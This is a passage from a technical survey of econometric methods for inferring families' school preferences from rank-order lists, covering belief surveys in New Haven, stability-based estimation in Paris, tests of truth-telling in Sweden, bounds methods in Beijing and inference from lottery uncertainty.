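The right-hand side is a weighted average of b and c, and she likes b at least as much as c, so the analyst wrongly concludes that she likes a no more than b. From the list alone, the analyst cannot tell whether an applicant has a low opinion of the school or thinks she is unlikely to get in.

### Asking families in New Haven

Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2018), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, surveyed families' beliefs about their chances instead of assuming them. They interviewed 417 households in New Haven, Connecticut, where pupils could list up to four high schools. The city used Immediate Acceptance in one of the two survey years and a very similar rule in the other. They asked families to imagine submitting a particular list and estimate their chances at the schools on it. Kapor and colleagues compared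 these estimates with chances they calculated by resampling, as in Cambridge.

Families' estimates of their admission chances were wrong by 37 percentage points on average. They underestimated their chances at a school ranked first by 12 points and overestimated their chances at one ranked second by 30 points, because they did not realise how much a lower rank would reduce their chances. Only 21% correctly answered a question about this penalty with three possible answers, fewer than if everyone had guessed at random.

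Among households that applied, 32% had listed another school ahead of the one they called their favourite. Almost half of these had a worse chance at the school they listed first than they would have had at their favourite. Families who were more confident of getting into their favourite were more likely to list it first, but their real chances made no difference once Kapor and colleagues accounted for beliefs. This supports the idea that families weigh their chances, but it also suggests that an analyst should use the chances families believe they have instead of the real ones.

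Kapor and colleagues could not ask about every possible list, so they modelled each family's error as a shift in how far the pupil seemed to be from a school's cutoff. The shift depends on the family's general optimism, the school, the pupil's priority and the school's position on the list. They fitted this model to the survey and to everyone's applications, which gave them a distribution of beliefs for the families they had not interviewed. They then estimated preferences with a sampler like Agarwal and Somaini's, using the believed chances instead of the real ones.

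When the analysis uses the beliefs that families reported in a survey, a switch to truthful ranking under Deferred Acceptance would benefit the average pupil by the equivalent of 3.9 fewer miles per trip. When it assumes that families' beliefs are accurate, the same switch would leave the average pupil worse off by the equivalent of 1.8 miles. If every family really had accurate beliefs, the existing rule would do better than Deferred Acceptance by 0.55 miles. Letting families express strong preferences therefore has some benefit in New Haven, but their mistakes about the odds of admission do more harm.

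The survey has weaknesses. The interviews took place after families had learned their results, and 28% of those who had applied did not correctly recall the school they had listed first. Kapor and colleagues found that errors in beliefs were about as large among those who remembered correctly. They also found no sign that getting a place had changed people's answers, but they could test this on only 186 families. Their model assumes that beliefs are independent of preferences, which would be false if families were more hopeful about their chances at schools they liked, though they saw little evidence of this in the survey.

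Agarwal and Somaini's estimates changed little when they assumed that families relied on the previous year's admission chances. This is reassuring only about mild errors, because families under that assumption still understood the rules and had nearly accurate information. The New Haven families made a more serious error, because they misunderstood how much rank mattered.

### What the data have to contain

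Even if the analyst knows every applicant's beliefs, each list only narrows the applicant's utilities to a region. To recover the whole distribution of utilities without assuming its shape, the analyst needs data in which similar people face different choices. Agarwal and Somaini prove that two kinds of variation can make this recovery possible.

The rules or the number of places may change while tastes stay the same. Suppose school a adds a classroom, which raises everyone's chance there from 10% to 30%, while the chances at b and c stay at 30% and 100%. Consider applicants who always keep c as their safe second choice. With a chance p at a, they prefer (a, c) to (b, c) when

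p(u_a − u_c) > 0.3(u_b − u_c).

With a 10% chance at a, an applicant lists it only if its advantage over c is more than three times that of b. With a 30% chance, she lists it if she likes it more than b. The share of applicants who switch is therefore the share for whom a's advantage is between one and three times b's. This includes the applicant in the example, whose ratio is 6 to 4. A long series of such changes would show the distribution in finer steps. But real systems have few priority groups and the data cover few years, so such changes usually give only partial identification, meaning bounds on the distribution.

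The alternative is to use something, usually distance, that shifts utility by a known amount and is unrelated to unobserved tastes. In the simplest case, a family chooses whether to apply to a single school, and applies if it values the school more than the journey. If 60% of families who live one mile away apply, and 45% of those who live two miles away do, then 15% of families value the school at between one and two miles of travel. With several schools, the analyst makes similar subtractions in several dimensions at once. The analyst cannot directly measure tastes worth more miles than anyone in the city has to travel. In their Cambridge estimates, Agarwal and Somaini rely on the normal distribution to fill such gaps.

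This reasoning fails if families who love a school move close to it. More families near the school will then apply for reasons other than the short journey, and the analyst will overestimate how much people mind travelling. Agarwal and Somaini found no sign of such moves in house prices (see the previous section). Their model also lets tastes differ between families with and without priority at a school, but neither step rules the problem out. Che and colleagues consider the assumption more credible when the data include detailed information about families.

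### Why almost any list fits

Researchers can rarely reject the assumption that families choose optimally by looking at their lists alone. Agarwal and Somaini prove that a list is optimal for some set of utilities whenever the applicant has a chance at each school on it and ranking a school higher improves her chance there. She does not need a chance at schools listed below one that is certain to admit her. In the two-slot example, (a, b) is a poor choice for the applicant, but it would be the best choice for someone who valued a at 100, b at 10 and c at 0. To that person it would be worth 12.7 points, and no other list would be worth more than 10.

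In Cambridge, 97.3% of the lists were optimal for some utilities if families had accurate beliefs. Given the theorem, this high figure is only weak evidence that families optimised. Agarwal and Somaini left the remaining pupils out of their main estimates. Most of these pupils had listed Graham & Parks second, where they had no chance, so excluding them could understate the appeal of popular schools. When Agarwal and Somaini instead assumed a small chance of admission at every listed school, the estimates hardly changed.

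For the same reason, the finding that a third of Cambridge families were naive depends heavily on the model. Agarwal and Somaini had to assume that families were either completely naive or perfectly informed, and that both types had the same distribution of tastes. If naive families liked popular schools more than strategic families did, researchers could not tell from the lists alone. Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell used a similar two-type model in Barcelona and estimated that over 94% of households were strategic. The two cities may really differ, but a researcher would need evidence from outside the lists, such as the New Haven survey, to be confident that they do.

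### Too many lists to compare

The method requires comparing the applicant's list with every other list they could have submitted. This is manageable in Cambridge, where 1,885 lists are possible, but ten schools and ten slots allow almost 9.9 million. Chilean college applicants can list up to ten of about 1,400 programmes, which gives more than 10^31 possible lists.

Che and colleagues describe a shortcut that Chade and Smith published in 2006. It applies when an applicant's chances at different schools are independent and the cost of applying depends only on the number of applications. The applicant starts with the school that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds whichever school raises the value of her list most. She stops when her list is full or no remaining school is worth the added cost, then ranks the chosen schools in her true order of preference.

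In the two-slot example, a alone is worth 1 point, b alone 2.4 and c alone 4, so she starts with c. Adding a would raise the total to 4.6 and adding b would raise it to 5.2, so she ends with (b, c), the best list. For a Chilean applicant with ten slots, this method takes fewer than 14,000 comparisons. The analyst also has to check whether an observed list is optimal. Larroucau and Rios showed that, with independent chances, the analyst only has to compare the list with others that differ from it by one school.

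Admission chances are not independent when schools use the same exam or lottery number and applicants do not yet know their result. Suppose the 10% and 30% chances at schools a and b both depend on one exam, and a has the higher cutoff. An applicant whom b rejects has no chance at a. If a rejects her, her chance at b falls from 30% to 22%, so the list (a, b) is worth 2.6 points instead of the 3.16 it would be worth if the chances were independent. Chade and Smith's procedure can then miss the best list. Ali and Shorrer found another efficient procedure for when all schools use a single score. Ajayi and Sidibé used it for high school admissions in Ghana, where pupils submit their lists before they sit the entrance exam.

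In some recent models, applicants do not look for the best list. In Idoux's model of middle school admissions in New York City, families build the list one step at a time, lose some utility for each programme they add, and ignore part of the effect that each choice has on the value of later ones. Wang and colleagues assume that applicants choose each entry as if it were the last, taking whichever programme has the highest expected utility at that point. In the two-slot example, an applicant who filled her list from the top in this way would put c first and be certain of 4 points, although another list would give her an expected 5.2. Such applicants choose too cautiously, so an analyst who assumed they were optimising would overestimate how much they like safe schools.

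Lee and Son, and Ajayi and Sidibé, model applicants who know only some of the schools and stop searching when learning about another is no longer worth the effort. An applicant may then leave a school off her list because she never considered it, in which case the omission is no evidence about her taste for the school or her chances of admission. Che and colleagues caution that these models rely on assumptions specific to each setting and may not carry over to others.

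## What does the final assignment reveal when the ranking is not trusted?

Agarwal and Somaini's method depends on what applicants believe about their chances, and an analyst who gets those beliefs wrong can repeat the error the method was meant to correct. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, avoid this problem by ignoring the submitted rankings and using only applicants' scores, schools' cutoffs and each applicant's final assignment. Their method is meant for Deferred Acceptance in places where pupils know their own scores when they apply.

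### The favourite within reach

A school that has filled its places has a cutoff equal to the lowest score it admitted, and a school with places to spare has a cutoff of zero. Suppose schools a, b, c and d have cutoffs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a pupil who scores 0.7 at every school gets a place at b. Her feasible set, the schools whose cutoffs she meets, is a, b and c. The assignment is stable if every pupil is at their favourite school in their feasible set. An analyst who assumes stability can therefore infer that she prefers b to both a and c, but not whether she prefers a to c or where she ranks d.

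Suppose her list was (b, a), and she left out d, her real favourite, because a score of 0.7 would not get her in. Weak truth-telling would wrongly imply that she prefers both a and b to d. The stability approach avoids this error by discarding any information the list might contain about d.

With the logit model, the probability that b is the best school in her feasible set is

P(b is chosen from {a, b, c}) = exp(V_b) / [exp(V_a) + exp(V_b) + exp(V_c)].

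Under weak truth-telling, the first factor of the likelihood has the same numerator, but its denominator also contains exp(V_d). If V_d = 2, V_b = 1 and V_a = V_c = 0, the formula gives b a probability of 58% with the feasible set and 22% with all four schools. As in the earlier examples, including a school she could not enter would make the estimate of its appeal too low. Under stability, the analyst estimates the appeal of d only from pupils who scored at least 0.8 and could have gone there.

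For all the pupils together, the analyst maximises

Σ_i [V_i,s(i) − ln Σ_k exp(V_ik)],

where s(i) is the school that pupil i attends and the inner sum runs over the schools in pupil i's feasible set. This is an ordinary logit model in which the option set differs from person to person. The analyst does not have to model beliefs or compare millions of possible lists, and can even do without the submitted lists. Akyol and Krishna had already made the same assumption to study high school admissions in Turkey, as Fack and colleagues acknowledge, but without working out when it holds.

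### Why untruthful lists can produce a stable assignment

Under Deferred Acceptance, a pupil gets the highest-ranked school on her list whose cutoff she meets. She will therefore get her favourite feasible school, meaning her favourite among those whose cutoffs she meets, as long as she lists it above any other feasible school. She can leave out or misplace d, because d will reject her wherever she ranks it.

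Inferring preferences from the final assignment relies on the student knowing which schools will be feasible. Suppose she prefers c to b, but leaves c off her list because its cutoff was 0.75 last year. If the cutoff then falls to 0.6, she ends up at b although she could have gotten into c. The assignment is not stable, and the analyst wrongly concludes that she prefers b.

Such surprises are rarer in large markets. One pupil's preferences and score are unpredictable, but the share of pupils who want a given school and have high scores varies much less when there are thousands of them. Fack and colleagues prove that the share of pupils who miss their favourite feasible school tends to zero as pupils and places grow in proportion while the number of schools stays the same. The proof relies on conditions that hold, for example, when all schools rank pupils by the same score. In their simulations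 with six schools, the cutoffs varied widely from one sample to the next with 100 pupils, but far less with 500.

This proof assumes that applicants choose their lists optimally, which the scholarship studies in an earlier section contradict. *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) allows applicants to make mistakes, as long as the mistakes do them little harm. In Australian college admissions, 35% of applicants who could have made an obvious mistake about a scholarship did so, but correcting it would have changed the assignment of at most 20% of those applicants, and perhaps only 1%. For Hungary, the paper cites a later version of Shorrer and Sóvágó's study, which found that 4% to 9% of the mistakes were harmful, a smaller share than in the 2017 version.

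Artemov and colleagues prove that, in a large market, almost every applicant may submit an untruthful list and almost every applicant still gets their favourite feasible school. Applicants can omit or misplace schools they have almost no chance of entering with little effect on their expected outcome. Leaving out a good school within reach does much more harm, and the theory assumes that applicants avoid this mistake. The proof would not cover a city where many families badly misjudge which schools they can get into.

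Even when nobody can gain by changing a list, the assignment may be unstable. Suppose pupil 3 from the first section lists only C, his last choice, and the other two pupils report truthfully. Pupil 1 gets B and pupil 2 gets A, their favourites. Pupil 3 has higher priority at A than pupil 2, so A is in his feasible set, and an analyst who assumes stability will conclude that he prefers C to A. But he would gain nothing by listing A. His application would displace pupil 2, who would take pupil 1's place at B. Pupil 1 would then take the place at A from pupil 3, who would try B without success and end up at C again.

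In this example A looks feasible for pupil 3 only because he did not apply there. Artemov and colleagues, who use a similar example, show that adding pupils and places does not by itself solve the problem. They rule the problem out by assuming that every combination of preferences and scores can occur, and that every pupil has at least a small chance of reporting truthfully. Under these assumptions, one pupil's list hardly moves the cutoffs in a large market. Their results do not extend to Immediate Acceptance, which gives pupils a reason to misreport even about schools they could enter.

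### When access is related to taste

The analyst can use stability to infer which school each pupil preferred among those she could enter. To estimate how much pupils in general like each school, Fack and colleagues need two more conditions.

Among pupils who look alike in the data, scores must be unrelated to unobserved tastes, the ε terms in the random utility model. This condition fails if pupils who especially want to attend school d study harder to get in. The pupils with access to d will then be unusually keen on it, and the analyst will overestimate its appeal to everyone else.

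Each pupil's feasible set must also be unrelated to her unobserved tastes. This condition can fail when a pupil's own application changes a cutoff, as pupil 3's does. In the extreme case, a school is feasible only for pupils who like it best. They all choose it, and the analyst cannot tell whether they like it slightly or far more than the alternatives. The risk shrinks as the market grows, because each pupil has less influence on the cutoffs. It disappears when all schools use the same score, since a pupil's feasible set then depends only on what pupils with higher scores have chosen.

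Even if both conditions hold, the analyst may have no evidence about the pupils of most interest. Suppose everyone in the four-school example scores either 0.7 or 0.9. Pupils who score 0.7 never have d in their feasible sets, so if their average taste for d differs from the high scorers', any value of V_d for them fits their choices equally well. More such pupils would not help. The analyst can assume that both groups like d equally, but the estimate then comes entirely from the high scorers, who may enjoy a selective school more than the others would.

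The remedy is to find pupils of similar ability who have access to different schools. In Paris, priority depends on marks from the last year of middle school but not on the national exam at the end of that year. Two pupils with the same exam results can therefore have different feasible sets, and Fack and colleagues use the exam results to account for the effect of ability on taste. Paris also gives low-income pupils a 300-point bonus on top of marks that range from 400 to 600. The bonus puts them ahead of everyone else in their district, so the analyst can observe what pupils with modest marks choose when selective schools are open to them. But these pupils may want different things from better-off pupils with the same marks, so the analyst has to rely on the utility model to infer the preferences of one group from the choices of the other.

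### Simulated pupils

Fack and colleagues first tried the method on simulated pupils, whose true preferences they knew. They generated 500 samples, each with 500 pupils who could list up to four of six schools. Only 39% of pupils satisfied weak truth-telling, but almost every pupil got their favourite feasible school. The table shows the average estimate across the samples, with the standard deviation in brackets.

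| Quantity | True value | Estimate under weak truth-telling | Estimate under stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal of school 3, compared with school 1 | 1.00 | −2.08 (0.14) | 1.05 (0.58) |
| Appeal of school 6, compared with school 1 | 2.50 | 0.23 (0.12) | 2.53 (0.45) |
| Effect of distance | −1.00 | −0.71 (0.08) | −1.01 (0.20) |
| Extra appeal of better schools to abler pupils | 3.00 | 9.40 (0.64) | 2.97 (2.29) |

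The estimates under weak truth-telling vary little between samples, but they are consistently wrong. School 3 is more attractive than school 1 but appears much less so, because many pupils leave it out of their rankings, given its few places and high cutoff. In the last row, the estimate of how much more school quality matters to abler pupils is far too high, because pupils with low scores leave out the good schools.

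Under stability, the average estimates are close to the truth, but a single sample can be far off. The standard deviation in the last row is 2.29, so an analyst with one year of data on 500 pupils could easily get an estimate close to zero or twice the real effect. The method uses one choice per pupil and discards the rest of the list, and few low-ability pupils have access to the best schools.

In a second set of simulations, Fack and colleagues removed the cap and charged pupils a negligible cost for each school after the first. Weak truth-telling then held for 79% of pupils, and assuming it held for everyone gave an average estimate of 2.24 for school 6, much closer to the true 2.50. An analyst might reasonably accept this error in return for more precise estimates, if there were a way to know that so few pupils had left out schools they liked.

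### High schools in Paris

The real data cover 1,590 pupils who applied in 2013 to the 11 public high schools in the southern district of Paris. They listed 6.6 schools on average, and 99% got a place in the district. Fack and colleagues found that almost every pupil who scored above the cutoff for one of the four most selective schools listed that school, but the share fell quickly as scores dropped below the cutoff. Even if pupils with better marks like selective schools more, that would not explain why the share begins to fall near the cutoff. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for distance and exam results. The cutoffs had changed little since 2012, so pupils could have guessed which schools would reject them.

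Fack and colleagues express a school's appeal as the number of extra kilometres a pupil would travel to attend it instead of School 1, one of the least popular in the district. The figures below are for a pupil with median exam results whose family does not have high socioeconomic status.

| School | Cutoff, as a percentile | Share of lists that include it | Appeal under weak truth-telling (km) | Appeal under stability (km) |
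|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 3 | 0 | 14% | −2.12 | 1.03 |
| School 8 | 24 | 39% | 1.59 | 4.46 |
| School 9 | 56 | 83% | 6.84 | 7.77 |
| School 10 | 51 | 92% | 7.84 | 7.25 |
| School 11 | 71 | 80% | 5.35 | 7.28 |

The estimate rises most for schools that many pupils left out. School 11 has the highest cutoff, and a fifth of pupils did not list it. It appears clearly less attractive than School 10 under weak truth-telling, but almost equal to it under stability. The confidence intervals for Schools 9, 10 and 11 overlap widely under stability, so we cannot tell from these data which of them pupils like best. The evidence that the two assumptions give different estimates is stronger for School 8, where the confidence intervals under each are far apart.

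High cutoffs cannot explain every difference. School 3 had places left over, so every pupil could have gone there and nobody had to leave it out for fear of rejection. But a pupil who expects to get into a school she prefers has no reason to list School 3, and with a cap of eight schools she may have no room for it. Under weak truth-telling, leaving it out implies that she likes it less than every school on her list, including those she ranked near the bottom, whereas stability implies only that she likes it less than the school she attends.

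Fack and colleagues also checked how well each set of estimates reproduces the data. The estimates based on stability predict the right school for 38% of pupils on average, against 22% for those based on weak truth-telling. This comparison favours the stability estimates because they were fitted to the assignment. But they also do better at predicting the lists, even though the weak truth-telling estimates were fitted to those. The stability estimates give an average probability of 62% to the order in which pupils ranked their top two schools, against 55% for the weak truth-telling estimates. For the order of the complete list, the probabilities are 2.5% and 1.2%.

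### Testing weak truth-telling

Comparing the two methods' estimates can also test weak truth-telling. Under weak truth-telling, a pupil lists her favourite schools in true order, so the first feasible school on her list is her favourite feasible school. Every pupil with a place is therefore at her favourite feasible school. If weak truth-telling holds, both methods should give the same estimates apart from sampling error, and the method that assumes it should be more precise because it uses more of the data. If pupils leave out schools they like but the assignment is still stable, only the stability estimates will be right, and the two sets of estimates should differ.

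Fack and colleagues measure the difference with a statistic that Jerry Hausman proposed in 1978:

T = (β_S − β_W)′ (Ω_S − Ω_W)⁻¹ (β_S − β_W).

Here β_S and β_W are the lists of coefficients estimated under stability and under weak truth-telling, and Ω_S and Ω_W are the matrices that describe their sampling error. With a single coefficient, T is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between their variances. For School 8 in Paris, the estimates differ by 2.87 kilometres. Their confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.513 and 0.250, which gives

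T = 2.87² / (0.513² − 0.250²) ≈ 41.

If weak truth-telling were true, T would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The full test compares all the coefficients at once and rejects weak truth-telling in Paris at the 1% level.

Andersson, Kessel and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on Swedish school admissions in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, a replication that shares its main title with the Paris study, and rejected weak truth-telling in 45 of 57 datasets. A working-paper version (Andersson, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) had reported 66 rejections in 75 datasets, after correcting for the number of tests. Those 75 datasets came from only 15 school districts, many of which contributed several years or grades, so they offer less independent evidence than 75 separate districts would. In 71 of the datasets, families could list as many schools as they liked, so a cap on list length cannot explain most of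 the rejections.

The test assumes that the assignment is stable and that the utility model is correct, so it can reject truth-telling when either assumption fails, even if families listed every school they liked. Suppose every family ranks truthfully, but pupils with high scores like selective schools more for reasons missing from the model. The stability method estimates the appeal of a selective school only from pupils who could get in, while the estimate based on weak truth-telling uses everyone who submitted a list. The two estimates will then differ even though every ranking is truthful.

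This is a real concern in Sweden. In the working paper, Andersson and colleagues describe each school by its average appeal, its walking distance and whether it is the nearest. Some districts also give priority to children who have a sibling at the school. These children are more likely to get in and probably more likely to want to go there, but the model has no term for siblings. Priority is then related to unobserved taste, which violates the first of the two conditions, so the test could reject truth-telling even if every list were truthful. The Paris model is richer because it includes exam results and family background, and Fack and colleagues support the test with the evidence on who listed the selective schools. They still warn that the test is not definitive proof against truth-telling.

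The feasible sets in the Swedish data are also partly artificial. In a first draft, Andersson and colleagues say they removed pupils who had not submitted a list, cut the number of places at each school by the same share, and reran the assignment. The resulting cutoffs may differ from those families actually faced.

If the test does not reject truth-telling, that is only weak evidence that pupils ranked schools truthfully. In the second set of simulations, where 21% of pupils violated weak truth-telling, the test detected this in only 37% of samples. Small datasets make detection harder. In the first draft, Andersson and colleagues rejected weak truth-telling in 31 of 33 datasets with more than 500 pupils and in 21 of 25 smaller ones. But a faulty utility model is also easier to detect in a large dataset, so the higher rejection rate could come from either untruthful rankings or a faulty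 model.

### Predicting the effects of a reform

The choice of method matters most when an authority wants to know what would happen under different rules. Suppose it gives the pupil with a score of 0.7 enough extra priority to enter d, her true favourite. An analyst who reruns the assignment with the pupil's old list, (b, a), will predict that she stays at b, but she will probably add d once she knows she can get in.

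Artemov and colleagues simulated a reform that brings popular colleges within reach of disadvantaged applicants. Reusing the old lists predicted the wrong college for as many as 40% of applicants. Preferences estimated under weak truth-telling predicted the wrong college for 25%, and those estimated under stability for 4.5%. The first two methods also made the reform look less beneficial than it was, because they understated how much disadvantaged applicants wanted the popular colleges. Both were close to the truth only when the simulated applicants all ranked truthfully.

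To predict the new assignment from the stability estimates, the analyst can assume that everyone will rank truthfully after the reform. The method is used because people do not rank truthfully, but the theorem about harmless mistakes implies that, in a large market, the assignment will be nearly the same as if they did. The analyst therefore does not need to predict the lists that applicants will submit.

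With real data, the error could be much larger than 4.5%. A reform of this kind affects applicants who never had access to popular colleges, and the stability method provides no direct evidence of how much these applicants want to attend those colleges. The analyst has to infer their tastes from those of applicants who did have access. If a city has no equivalent of the low-income bonus in Paris, the prediction for these applicants depends almost entirely on the utility model.

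## Which parts of an untruthful ranking can still be used?

The stability method uses only the school each pupil ends up at, not the rest of her list, so its estimates are imprecise. An analyst can use more of the list without assuming weak truth-telling, but has to work out which parts the pupil had reason to report truthfully.

### The order of the listed schools

A list is dominated if some other list never gets the pupil a worse school and sometimes gets her a better one. Under Deferred Acceptance, Haeringer and Klijn's theorem about caps implies that a pupil can't gain by listing her chosen schools in an order that differs from her true preferences. If pupils avoid dominated lists, the analyst can trust the order of the schools they list, but can conclude nothing from the schools they leave out.

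Fack and colleagues compare this assumption with the other two in a small example. Schools a, b, c and d have cutoffs of 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and a pupil who scores 0.5 at all of them lists (a, c) and gets c. Weak truth-telling implies that she prefers a to c, and c to both b and d. Stability implies only that she prefers c to d, the other school whose cutoff she meets. The assumption that she avoids dominated lists implies that she prefers a to c. Stability does not imply this, because her score is below a's cutoff.

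For a whole population, the order of the lists puts bounds on how many people prefer one school to another. Suppose 40% of pupils list a above b, 25% list b above a, and the other 35% leave out at least one of the two. Everyone in the first group prefers a, so at least 40% of all pupils do. Everyone in the second group prefers b, so at most 75% of all pupils prefer a. In general,

P(lists a above b) ≤ P(prefers a to b) ≤ 1 − P(lists b above a).

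The true share is 40% if everyone in the remaining group prefers b, and 75% if everyone in it prefers a. In a logit model, V_a − V_b could then be anything from −0.41 to 1.10, so the analyst can't tell which school is more popular. The difference is only partially identified, which means that with data on more pupils the analyst could estimate the two ends of the interval more precisely, but they would not move closer together.

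Among the 65% of pupils who list both schools, about 62% (40/65) rank a higher. This share may not hold for all pupils, because those who leave out a school may differ from those who list it. If a is selective, many pupils may have left it out because of their marks, and they may like it more or less than the pupils who listed it.

The interval's width equals the share of pupils who do not list both schools, so shorter lists make it wider. If a tighter cap reduced the two groups to 15% and 10%, the share who prefer a could lie anywhere between 15% and 90%. The width also depends on which schools the analyst compares. In the Paris data, 92% of pupils listed School 10 and 80% listed School 11. At least 72% therefore listed both, so the interval for this pair is at most 28 points wide. Only 14% listed School 3, so any interval that involves it is at least 86 points wide.

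To estimate a utility model, the analyst calculates such bounds for many pairs of schools and looks for parameters β that satisfy them all. Fack and colleagues measure how badly a set of parameters fails with

T(β) = Σ_j [min(0, m_j(β)/σ_j(β))]²,

where m_j is the average margin by which the model satisfies inequality j, and σ_j is the standard deviation of that margin. Inequalities that hold add nothing to the total. The confidence interval for a parameter contains every value for which the violations are small enough to be sampling error. Fack and colleagues use only pairs of schools, because too few pupils list any given three. They warn that even so, the intervals are often too wide to be useful.

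The assumption also rules out harmless mistakes. For example, the Hungarian college applicants who ranked an unfunded place above the funded version would appear not to want the money. Applicants have little reason to rank a school carefully if they are certain to get in or have no chance, so Che and colleagues, in their survey, consider the assumption best suited to settings where no school is either certain or impossible to get into.

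### Combining the order with the assignment

Under stability alone, the analyst learns about schools a and b mainly from pupils who could have entered both and went to one of them. If pupils also avoid dominated lists, everyone who listed both schools provides evidence, including pupils both would have rejected. Fack and colleagues combine the two sources by requiring the model to match the number of pupils assigned to each school while penalising any violation of the bounds.

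They tried this on the simulated pupils from the previous section, who could list four of six schools. The average estimates stayed close to the truth, but precision hardly improved. The standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.57 for School 3, from 0.45 to 0.43 for School 6, and from 2.29 to 2.26 for the extra appeal of better schools to abler pupils. The gain was a little larger in the simulations without a cap, where the figure for School 3 fell from 0.58 to 0.53. The gains were probably small partly because a bound affects the estimate only when the estimate would otherwise violate it. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in every sample, so they were wider than they needed to be.

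In Budapest's secondary school admissions, the order of pupils' lists does more than add precision, because pupils' feasible sets are unknown. Pupils list only four schools on average, and each school ranks only its applicants, so an analyst cannot tell whether a school would have admitted a pupil who did not apply. In *What Happens when Separate and Unequal School Districts Merge?*, Aue, Klein and Ortega (2020) jointly estimated how pupils rank schools and how schools rank pupils. Their Gibbs sampler draws utilities that agree with the order of every list and make the observed assignment stable. In simulations, its estimates were correct on average.

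### Bounds when the order may be false

Under Immediate Acceptance, a pupil may gain by listing her second choice first, so the analyst can't assume that the order reflects her preferences. Some lists are still dominated, meaning that a family should avoid them whatever it believes about its chances. *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* (He, 2017) studies 914 pupils who could apply to four middle schools in 1999, with a lottery as the only source of priority. Families also had outside options, such as sitting a school's own entrance exam or paying for a place. A list is dominated if, for example, it puts first a school that the family likes less than its outside option.

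The only assumption He makes is that families never submit dominated lists of this sort. The model then gives exact probabilities for some lists and bounds for others, and He uses both to estimate preferences. This approach fitted the data better than models in which everyone was truthful or everyone submitted the best possible list.

Because the estimates do not depend on what families believed, He could use them to check whether families had judged their chances well. The families were too cautious. They put the best school, which had only 63 places, first less often than was in their interest, and wealthier and better-educated parents were no better at choosing a list. An analyst who assumed that every list was optimal would have mistaken some of this caution for a low opinion of the school. However, the estimates depend not only on the absence of dominated lists but also on He's assumptions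 that tastes are independent across schools and unrelated to how far away a family lives.

A bounds study of Seoul also produced intervals narrow enough to be informative. In simulations with the Seoul estimates, Immediate Acceptance was more efficient than Deferred Acceptance, but families who ranked truthfully were worse off for doing so. In Beijing, if other families had behaved as they did in the data, a switch to Deferred Acceptance would have hurt the average truthful family as much as an 8% longer journey to school. About 27% of truthful families would have been better off and 55% worse off.

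Li and Mourifié (2025), in *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems*, apply similar reasoning to predictions about reforms. They analyse Deferred Acceptance using restrictions on behaviour, without fully specifying applicants' utilities or beliefs about admission.

### Why a lottery makes lists more informative

Many American school districts use Deferred Acceptance but break ties by lottery, and pupils usually apply before they know their lottery numbers. The original stability method does not fit these districts, because pupils can't tell which schools will be open to them. *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences* (Che, Hahm and He, 2024) shows that this uncertainty can help the analyst.

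Suppose three schools admit pupils by score, with cutoffs of 0.8 at a, 0.5 at b and 0.2 at c. A pupil who knows that her score is 0.3 can get into only c. Whether she lists (c), (b, c) or (c, b, a), she gets c, so the analyst learns nothing about her preferences from the assignment, and she has no reason to be careful about the rest of her list.

Now suppose the score is a lottery number between 0 and 1 that she learns only after applying, and that she prefers b to a and a to c. If she lists c above b, she will get the wrong school half the time, whenever her number is above 0.5, so she has a strong reason to put b above c. She can leave out a without loss, because she prefers b and b is open whenever a is. If she submits (b, c), the analyst can infer that she prefers b to c. The analyst can also infer that she prefers b to a, although a is not on her list, because with a number high enough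 for a, she would have been assigned to b.

A report is generally informative where it could affect the outcome. Applicants have reason to rank an option carefully if they might be offered it, but if they are sure to be refused, they may put it anywhere or leave it out. A comparison between two options is likewise reliable only if both might be open at once, because otherwise the applicant never has to choose between them.

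In the extreme case, every school holds its own lottery and nobody has priority anywhere. Any combination of schools may then be open to a pupil, so any swap or omission in her list could lose her a place she wants. Che, Hahm and He prove that a truthful list is the only one that always gets her the best school open to her, so an analyst of a large market can treat the lists as truthful. Most real systems have priority groups or use one lottery number for all schools, so some mistakes can be harmless.

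### Comparing schools across lottery draws

To infer each pupil's preferences, Che, Hahm and He rerun the lottery and the assignment many times, recording which schools are open to the pupil in each draw and which one she gets. For each draw, they infer that she prefers the school she gets to every other school open to her. They then link these comparisons, so if she prefers x to y and y to z, they infer that she prefers x to z.

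In their example, which the survey by Che and colleagues also uses, there are six schools, a to f, and the pupil submits the list (e, d, c, b). The simulated draws produce four feasible sets:

| Schools open to her | Probability | School she gets | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, e | 40% | e | e over d |
| a, b | 30% | b | b over a |
| a, b, c | 25% | c | c over a and b |
| b, e | 5% | e | e over b |

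She prefers e to b and b to a, so she also prefers e to a. Altogether, the analyst can conclude that she prefers e to d, b and a, prefers c to b and a, and prefers b to a.

This settles six of the fifteen possible pairs. The analyst can't compare c with e, d with a, b or c, or f with any other school. The list puts e above c, but the two are never open together. If she had submitted (c, e, d, b) instead, she would have got the same school in every draw. Dropping d would also have changed nothing, because d is open only when she gets e. Weak truth-telling would settle every pair except a and f, including some whose order made no difference to where she went.

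An analyst who trusted only the order of the listed schools would also get six comparisons, but a different set. The analyst would conclude that the student prefers e to c, and d to both b and c, but would learn nothing about a because it is not on her list. Che, Hahm and He's method gives three comparisons with a, because a was open in more than half the draws and, with her list, she was always assigned to another school.

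A pupil may not bother to avoid a mistake that is unlikely to lose her a better place. The list (c, b, e, d) would have changed her assignment only in the last row of the table, which has a probability of 5%. Che, Hahm and He allow for this by taking the feasible sets in order of likelihood, most likely first, until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and ignoring the rest. With a threshold of 95%, the analyst ignores the last row and can no longer compare e with b or a. If the analyst uses only the most likely set, the list shows only that the pupil prefers e to d.

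A single lottery draw, even the real one, would be a poor substitute for this procedure, because the pupil might have ignored that draw as unlikely when she made her list. If the real lottery numbers are missing, an analyst who needs only one simulated draw could also keep redrawing until the results looked convenient.

The theoretical case for the method is a theorem that extends the large-market result of Artemov and colleagues to uncertain priorities. It shows that, in large markets, nearly all pupils get their favourite open school whatever the lottery draw. The theorem does not cover school systems where a cap on list length forces pupils to leave out schools they might get into.

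### Choosing how much of the list to trust

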